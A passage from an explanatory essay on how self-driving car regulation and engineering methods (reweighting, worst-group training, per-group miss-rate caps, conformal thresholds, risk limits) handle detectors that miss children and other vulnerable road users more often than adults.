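The ban probably does not apply to a detector that misses children more often than adults. The detector does not assign weights to people, and its error occurs before the software has recognised any danger. Missing a child is equivalent to giving that child a weight of zero, so a lawyer could argue that a company that knowingly releases such software has in effect chosen that weight. This argument is difficult to make because both laws, as worded, regulate how a system chooses between dangers it has recognised.

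The ban is also unlikely to stop engineers from correcting unequal detection by giving images of children more weight in training. This uses age to help the car detect people, but does not set whose life it should protect first.

### Safety rules that look at the average

Elsewhere, the EU regulation requires manufacturers to show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, including risk from detection errors such as missed detections. But it defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, compared with human driving in comparable services and situations.

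Suppose children make up 3% of the people on the road and face the same risk as everyone else. If a fleet doubles their risk and cuts everyone else's by 30%, the overall level is

$$0.97 \times 0.7 + 0.03 \times 2 \approx 0.74$$

Overall risk has fallen by 26%, so the fleet passes. A strict regulator could insist on comparing similar situations, such as streets around schools. If half the people on those streets were children, the same fleet would raise overall risk there by 35% and fail. The regulation does not clearly require such a comparison, and it lets manufacturers define the acceptance criteria.

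The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected in its comments on the draft that the compliance tests did not systematically include wheelchair users or e-scooter riders. The final text names wheelchair users among the road users a car may have to detect, but naming them does not limit how often the car can miss them.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the ban unchanged and added rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. Each manufacturer must specify the smallest vulnerable road user that its system can detect. In tests, the car must stop for an object of that size in places such as ramps, bends and parking spaces.

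This forces manufacturers to state a detection limit they could otherwise withhold. But because they choose the size, a system that cannot detect a toddler could pass these tests with a larger dummy. This is less likely because other provisions require the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path and allow the approval authority to ask for additional tests.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details to a Statement of Safety Principles, on which the government began collecting evidence in June 2025. The principles must aim for self-driving cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Self-driving cars could meet both aims on average while one group fared worse, but the Act allows ministers to add a principle about fairness between groups.

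Many countries base their vehicle rules on UN regulations, so a UN requirement to report results by group would have a wide effect. The EU's 2026 amendment already adapts several definitions to the UN framework. In the United States, neither the federal braking rule nor the companies' crash reports to NHTSA have produced public injury rates for children or wheelchair users hit by robotaxis.

### Measuring what the car should ignore

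Removing a trait from a system's inputs does not remove errors that depend on that trait. Li and colleagues tested detectors that received no information about age, and the researchers could find the gap between children and adults only because annotators had labelled who was a child.

The bans allow such labels, since they govern how a car behaves in an emergency, not how engineers test it. Privacy law is the bigger obstacle. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Bonnefon and colleagues would require explicit consent for any use not necessary for the car to function properly. A company could reasonably reply that a car that overlooks children is not functioning properly, so checking for this is necessary.

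If consent is required, it is hard to get from people on the street. As Bonnefon and colleagues recognise, a pedestrian walking past a robotaxi has no realistic way to opt out of being recorded. The GDPR protects data about ethnic origin and health more strictly than data about age, so it should be easier to check a detector for performance gaps by age than by skin tone or disability.

The records the law requires do not solve this problem. After an accident or near miss in Germany, the operator must store data such as the car's position, speed and software version, and the weather. The federal vehicle authority may pass the non-personal data to universities for accident research. But neither the German list nor the EU's list of data a car must record includes whether the person in danger was a child or used a wheelchair.

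Collecting more data on personal characteristics carries risks. A fleet that sorts people on the street by ethnicity or disability could be used for surveillance, and engineers could later use labels created for a safety test in a planner. People also make mistakes when they judge these traits from pictures. But a company that collects no labels cannot know whom its cars fail to detect. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that biased data and algorithms may represent women, children and people with darker skin badly. They recommend that independent bodies, with members from consumer or user organisations, audit the software.

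A company can do much of this testing without labelling strangers. It could recruit volunteers, with parents' consent for children, and keep the labels out of the cars. If a detector misses 10% of children and 5% of adults, a test with about 435 people in each group would have an 80% chance of finding the difference. But staged scenes may not resemble real streets, and the company would need enough data for each condition it wanted to check, such as darkness or rain.

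Keeping the labels out of the cars no longer works if the cars are supposed to treat some people differently on the road. Bonnefon and colleagues would allow extra protection for a group only if cars can recognise its members reliably. A car can give children some extra protection without identifying them as children by slowing down for anyone who is short or moves unpredictably, though it will sometimes slow for a short adult. But to take extra care around a blind pedestrian, it may have to recognise a white cane and so infer a disability.

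## Setting safety limits for each group of road users

A company that knows its cars overlook children more often than adults can change how the detector learns, where its thresholds are set, or how the planner weighs risk. To compare these remedies, we can use a hypothetical camera detector whose data contain 97% adults and 3% children. In single images, it misses 24% of the adults and 44% of the children, close to the averages Li and colleagues found for eight research detectors. Out of 10,000 people, it misses 2,328 of 9,700 adults and 132 of 300 children, or 24.6% overall.

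### More examples of children

The obvious remedy is more training images of children. Suppose their miss rate falls by a fifth each time the number of examples doubles (an invented figure). After *k* doublings it is

$$m_k = 0.8^k \times 44\%$$

Doubling the number of children in the training data three times, from 300 to 2,400, brings the children's rate down to 22.5%, slightly below the adults' rate. This need not make the results worse for adults, but each doubling requires finding and labelling twice as many new images as the one before.

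Engineers can save some of that work by copying or generating examples. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that repeats lidar scans containing rare objects and pastes those objects into other scenes. The method worked well for moderately rare classes such as bicycles but did little for the rarest, such as strollers. Copying a scan of a child gives the model no new clothes, poses or body shapes to learn from.

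Artificial images can do better if they keep people recognisable. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) turned 4,266 daytime street images into night scenes and reused the boxes already drawn around the pedestrians. While training the image generator, they penalised it for distorting or removing people. A detector trained on daytime images missed 20% of pedestrians in real night images, and 16% after further training on the artificial ones. Training on 4,000 real night images instead lowered the rate to 14%, as did adding about 850 real images to the artificial set. These rates are averages over several fixed levels of false alarms, so the detector did not improve simply by raising more false alarms.

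A second detector's miss rate fell only from 19% to 18%. Two other image generators raised the first detector's miss rate, to 21% and 37%, probably because the generators blurred, darkened or altered the pedestrians. The study didn't separate children from adults, though the first detector's miss rate for small pedestrians fell from 17% to 14%.

Adding examples of a hard case does not necessarily harm performance on easy ones. In *Scenic*, a 2020 paper on simulated training data, researchers added images of cars partly hidden behind other cars. The system became better at detecting overlapping cars and performed as well as before on the original images.

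Better use of the sensors may do more than extra images to help cars detect children. Ma and colleagues retrained a standard lidar detector on every type of object labelled in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Its average precision was 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for children. They then changed the training and combined the lidar detector with a separate camera detector, which raised the scores to 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children. The score for children was 37.0 within 30 metres of the car but only 1.5 beyond that.

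These scores overstate the danger, because labeling a child as an adult counts as an error even though the car would still brake. But the usual nuScenes benchmark hides the problem completely by merging children and adults into one pedestrian class, which is mostly adults.

### Giving each child more weight

Reweighting leaves the images alone and changes how much each error counts during training. A common rule, which *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) also uses, makes the weight inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. With *G* groups,

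$$L = \sum_g w_g\,\frac{N_g}{N}\,L_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{N}{G\,N_g} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g L_g$$

In the imaginary system, one child then counts as much as 32 adults. Duplicating each child's image about 32 times has a similar effect. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), a paper on software that estimates where people are looking, describes both methods.

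Suppose engineers can train a version that misses 34% of children and 25% of adults. It detects 30 more children but misses 97 more adults. If we use the miss rate as a stand-in for the training error, the plain average rises from 24.6% to 25.3%, so ordinary training would reject this version. If the two groups are weighted equally, the average falls from 34% to 29.5%, so training would select it.

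Any weight above about 3.2 adults per child leads to the same choice. The weight therefore sets how many extra missed adults are acceptable for each extra child found. The inverse-share rule puts it at 32 only because of the share of children in the dataset, and would put it at 99 if children made up 1% of the data.

The two groups' interests don't always conflict. Reweighting by skin tone raised scores for both groups in the test by Wilson and colleagues.

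### Training for the worst-off group

A stricter method adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the largest group error as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a paper on medical data, explains that this is the same as preparing for the least favourable mix of groups. For a car, that mix might be the street outside a school when classes end.

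When a detector is judged by its worst-group error, improvements for adults do not affect the score as long as children have the higher error. A detector that missed 43% of both groups would score better than the original, which missed 24% of adults and 44% of children, although it would find only 3 more children and miss 1,843 more adults. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes a refinement that minimises the worst group's error first and then, among the solutions that tie, the second worst. With this refinement, missing 24% of adults and 43% of children ranks above missing 43% of both, but missing 43% of both still ranks above the original.

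Real training seldom involves such a poor trade-off. A more practical problem is that a large network can memorise the 300 children in its training data and still fail to recognise a new one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that a low worst-group error in training need not carry over to new data, and stresses regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. These papers do not test the method on pedestrian detectors, so its value for driving is uncertain.

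### A cap on every group's miss rate

Engineers could instead set a maximum miss rate, *c*, for every group and look for the detector with the fewest misses overall that meets it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,m_g(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad m_g(\theta) \le c \ \text{ for every group } g$$

The table compares four possible changes to the imaginary detector. The last five columns show whether each change counts as an improvement under a given goal or, for the cap, whether the result stays within it.

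| Adults missed | Children missed | People missed per 10,000 | Plain average | Equal group weights | Worst group | Smaller gap | Cap of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34% | 2,527 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 43% | 43% | 4,300 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 44% | 44% | 4,400 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 24% | 30% | 2,418 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows why equal miss rates are a poor goal. Engineers could equalize the rates by making the detector miss about a quarter of the adults it now finds, which would not protect any children. A company could end up with a similar result by choosing the detector with the smallest gap, as would have happened with CSP in the tests by Li and colleagues.

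A company that exceeds the cap for children cannot meet it by making adults less safe. In the last row, the detector finds 42 more children. A gap of six points remains, which seems acceptable given that neither group becomes less safe. A cap can still allow some harm, since a detector that missed 30% of both groups would also meet it. Minimising total misses within the cap discourages this, and a regulator could also forbid any increase in a group's miss rate. The level of the cap matters too, since the original detector would already meet a cap of 50%.

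### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

To meet a cap without retraining, engineers can lower the detector's confidence threshold. Conformal risk control is a method for deciding how far. Engineers run the detector on *n* labelled images that it hasn't seen in training, each showing one child. At each threshold τ, they record the share of children missed, R̂(τ). They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

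$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the cap. The second term adds one imaginary missed child as a safety margin. With a cap of 30% and 300 children, the detector may miss at most 89 of them. With 10 children it may miss 2, and with only 2 children no threshold qualifies. The chance of missing the child in the next image is then at most 30%, as long as that image comes from the same kinds of street, light and weather as the test images.

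This guarantee holds on average over many runs of the procedure, but a company may run it only once. With 300 children, the true miss rate could easily be two or three points above the cap. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in crashes, notes that the error in a group's threshold shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so halving the error takes four times as many children. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter approach that keeps the error below the limit with high probability. For 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below the 30% cap, the detector could miss only about 76 of the 300 children.

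A guarantee for all road users together doesn't extend to each group. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this point about classes of object. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to object detectors in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, and Taylor and colleagues tried it in bad weather with a 20% cap on missed objects. A single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Meeting the same cap at night produced many times more false alarms.

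Separate thresholds work only if the car can determine which one applies. The researchers' camera-based weather estimators failed to single out fog. Age is harder still, because the car would have to recognise a child before detecting that anyone was there. The simplest solution is to use one threshold for everyone, set at the lowest level any group needs. This also benefits adults, but the false alarms affect everyone.

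If the detector produces no box for a person, no threshold can recover that person. Taylor and colleagues found that 11 to 18% of objects got no box. If 35% of the children in the imaginary system got no box, meeting a 30% cap on misses would require better training or another sensor.

### Lower thresholds for small or unclear figures

A car can measure a figure's size in the image without knowing the person's age. Suppose 100 of the 132 missed children and 1,200 of the 2,328 missed adults look small, and a lower detection threshold for small figures recovers 40% of them. The detector finds 40 more children and 480 more adults, so the miss rates fall to 30.7% for children and 19.1% for adults. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms from things like bins and signposts. If a small figure is far away, the car can ease off the accelerator and wait for a clearer view.

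Taylor and colleagues propose a more general rule of this kind. A second model estimates the probability *p* that a box contains a real object, based on its size, position, surroundings and the detector's own outputs. The software keeps the box if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ is the number of false alarms that engineers accept to avoid one miss. This is the braking rule from the Tempe case applied to detection. If λ is 10, the software keeps any box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. But the estimates were too low in fog, where 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real. Even a rule that uses no group labels can therefore overlook more people in unusual conditions.

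In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, lower thresholds also narrowed some gaps that nobody had targeted. But the researchers could not divide the false alarms between groups, because a false alarm involves no pedestrian. A table of results by group therefore shows who benefits from a lower threshold but omits the people it puts at risk, such as a motorcyclist behind a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there.

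### Small and overlapping groups

A cap on a broad group can hide a failure within it. If 12% of the children appear at night, a detector could miss 60% of them and 25.9% of the rest, and still meet a 30% cap for children as a whole. Engineers could set a separate cap for children at night, but with only 36 among the 300, the measured rate could be off by 15 points. If they also separated wheelchair users, partly hidden people and different kinds of weather, many groups would be empty.

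*CHOIR* cites proofs that no method can give an exact guarantee for every combination of traits without becoming too cautious to be useful. So somebody has to list the groups in advance, and people outside those groups get only the general guarantee. A sensible list would start with groups that are easy to overlook and likely to be hurt, such as children near schools and adults on unlit roads. For a 1% cap on misses, the rule of three implies testing about 300 members of each group without a miss.

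Narrowing one gap between groups can widen another. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general detector further on pedestrian images, its miss rate at a threshold of 0.75 fell from 62.0% to 56.8%, and the gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 percentage points. But the gap between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. The detector did worse on people seen from the side, who are the most likely to be crossing the road.

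Uncertain group labels are a smaller obstacle. With the method in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), a person who is 60% likely to be a child would count toward the child group with a weight of 0.6 during training. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* mentions algorithms that do nearly as well as worst-group training without group labels. A company would still need those labels to check the result.

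### Fewer misses and fewer injuries

All the remedies so far improve detection in single images. Ma and colleagues warn that safety also depends on tracking, forecasting and planning, so a better detection score may prevent few injuries. How early the car detects someone is a better measure. At 25 mph, detecting a child half a second sooner gives the car another 5.6 metres to stop, and a hard stop from that speed takes about 9. Engineers could replay recorded drives with the old and new detectors and compare when the car would have started braking for each group. They would also need to count any additional needless stops. If a lower threshold prevented two injuries to children but caused three to people in rear-end crashes, the cap would have moved harm instead of reducing it. Some people might still favour the change, but they should know that it injures some people to protect others.

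### Capping the risk to one person

A better detector doesn't determine how the planner divides risk among the people it finds. One way to protect them individually is to choose the path *u* with the lowest cost, but only among paths that keep each person's expected harm below a limit:

$$\min_u\ \text{cost}(u) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i(u) \le R_{\max} \ \text{ for every person } i$$

In the example of the truck and the cyclist, the cyclist's risk is 5 units if the car stays near the truck and 6 if it moves toward her. A limit of 5.5 on her risk keeps the car near the truck, even though total risk is higher there. A limit of 4 rules out both positions, so the car has to slow down or wait. In Geisslinger's simulations, a risk limit cut total harm by about a fifth.

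Limits on individual risk avoid levelling down, since raising the occupant's risk never helps the car meet the cyclist's limit. Their main weakness is that they apply to one encounter at a time. If a cyclist meets 2,000 such cars a year and each stays just within a limit of 5.5 ten-millionths, her expected harm for the year is about 0.0011. If all of that harm were death, her chance of dying would be roughly 1 in 900. A limit that seems very low for one car may therefore be far too high for a fleet. The limits also don't protect a child whom the detector misses.

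### Penalising the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst fraction β of possible outcomes. If *H* is the harm and *E* denotes an average over all outcomes,

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(H) = \min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{\beta}\,E\big[\max(H-t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Suppose one path has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone (harm 1), and another has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a minor injury (harm 0.06). Expected harm is 0.001 on the first path and 0.0012 on the second, so a planner that minimises expected harm chooses the first. In the worst 1% of outcomes, however, average harm is 0.1 on the first path and 0.06 on the second. A planner that minimises this average, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), chooses the second path, which has slightly higher expected harm but a lower risk of death.

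Unlike the Munich planner's maximin term, CVaR accounts for probability. If the chance of death on the first path were one in a million, CVaR would favour that path, while maximin would still reject it.

In ordinary driving, though, CVaR may change nothing. If the chance of any harm is smaller than β, the worst fraction contains all the harm there is, and

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(H) = \frac{E[H]}{\beta}$$

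This ranks paths exactly as expected harm does. If the probability of a collision is around one in 100,000, β would have to be smaller than that to change the ranking. The planner would then depend on estimates of extremely rare events, for which it has the least data. CVaR is more useful in dangerous moments, when harm is fairly likely and the car can still influence how bad it will be.

### Ranking safety above comfort

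With a weighted sum, enough comfort or saved time can always outweigh some risk to a person. Lexicographic planning prevents this by comparing paths on human safety first, and on traffic rules, progress and comfort only if the paths are equally safe. A rulebook also prevents it but is more flexible, because engineers can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

If the planner strictly ranked safety above convenience, the car would barely move, because driving a little slower nearly always reduces risk a little. Engineers therefore have to treat small differences in risk as ties, and the threshold they choose sets a new trade-off between safety and convenience. If the threshold is one unit, the planner may add up to one unit of risk to save any amount of time, even a single second.

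Tolerances can also lead to circular rankings. Suppose three paths carry risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 units, the riskier ones are faster, and a difference of 0.8 units counts as a tie but a difference of 1.6 does not. The second path beats the first on speed because their risks tie, and the third beats the second for the same reason, but the first beats the third on safety. Comparing every path with the safest one available avoids the circle.

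Ranking safety above comfort also does not determine whose safety comes first. Safety includes both the cyclist's and the car occupant's, so engineers would still need a cap on individual risk or a way to weigh one person's harm against another's to decide where the car should drive.

### Recording the choice and deciding who makes it

Every remedy depends on a number that engineering alone cannot supply, such as a cap of 30% or a tolerance of one unit. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose writing these choices down in an ethics assurance case. Engineers already use assurance cases to argue that a system is safe, by breaking the argument into claims and attaching evidence to each. For the imaginary detector, the ethics version might contain:

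- **The requirement:** the detector misses no more than 30% of any listed group, with the reasons for that figure and for the list.
- **The design:** the training weights and thresholds meant to achieve this, and the extra false alarms they cause.
- **The evidence:** miss rates by group, with the number of people tested and the margin of error.
- **Monitoring:** repeat tests after software updates and in new cities, and a plan for what happens if a group's rate exceeds the cap.

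British law requires companies to reduce a system's overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet this standard while distributing the risk differently, so choosing one of them is an ethical decision. One policy they describe is to reduce every group's risk by the same amount, which might lower the miss rate from 24% to 20% for adults and from 44% to 40% for children, leaving the gap unchanged. Another is to reduce every group's risk to the same level, which might bring both rates to 24%. This would close the gap, but if engineers cannot get children's rate down to 24%, it creates pressure to let adults' rate rise.

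They also think developers have a duty to tell the public about these tradeoffs. If a car puts its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', both groups should know, because people cannot give informed consent to a risk nobody has explained to them. But pedestrians who object after reading the explanation are still exposed to the risk, because they have to cross the road.

The proposal sets out a procedure but does not recommend particular values. A company could follow it and document an unfair choice perfectly. Menon and Alexander had also yet to try their method on a working case study. The method would still give regulators and courts a record of the choice to examine, which the weights in a trained network do not provide.

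Companies shouldn't set the limits alone. They know best what their detectors can achieve, but loose limits save them money, and Menon and Alexander observe that those who make the decisions are not personally exposed to the resulting risks. A public vote or survey would have a different bias, since drivers and passengers greatly outnumber wheelchair users. A regulator could list the groups and set a maximum miss rate for each after hearing from the people most at risk, and let companies choose how to meet these limits. The regulator would need the companies' test data to know which limits were achievable, and outside auditors to check that a company had not met its limits by testing on easy streets.
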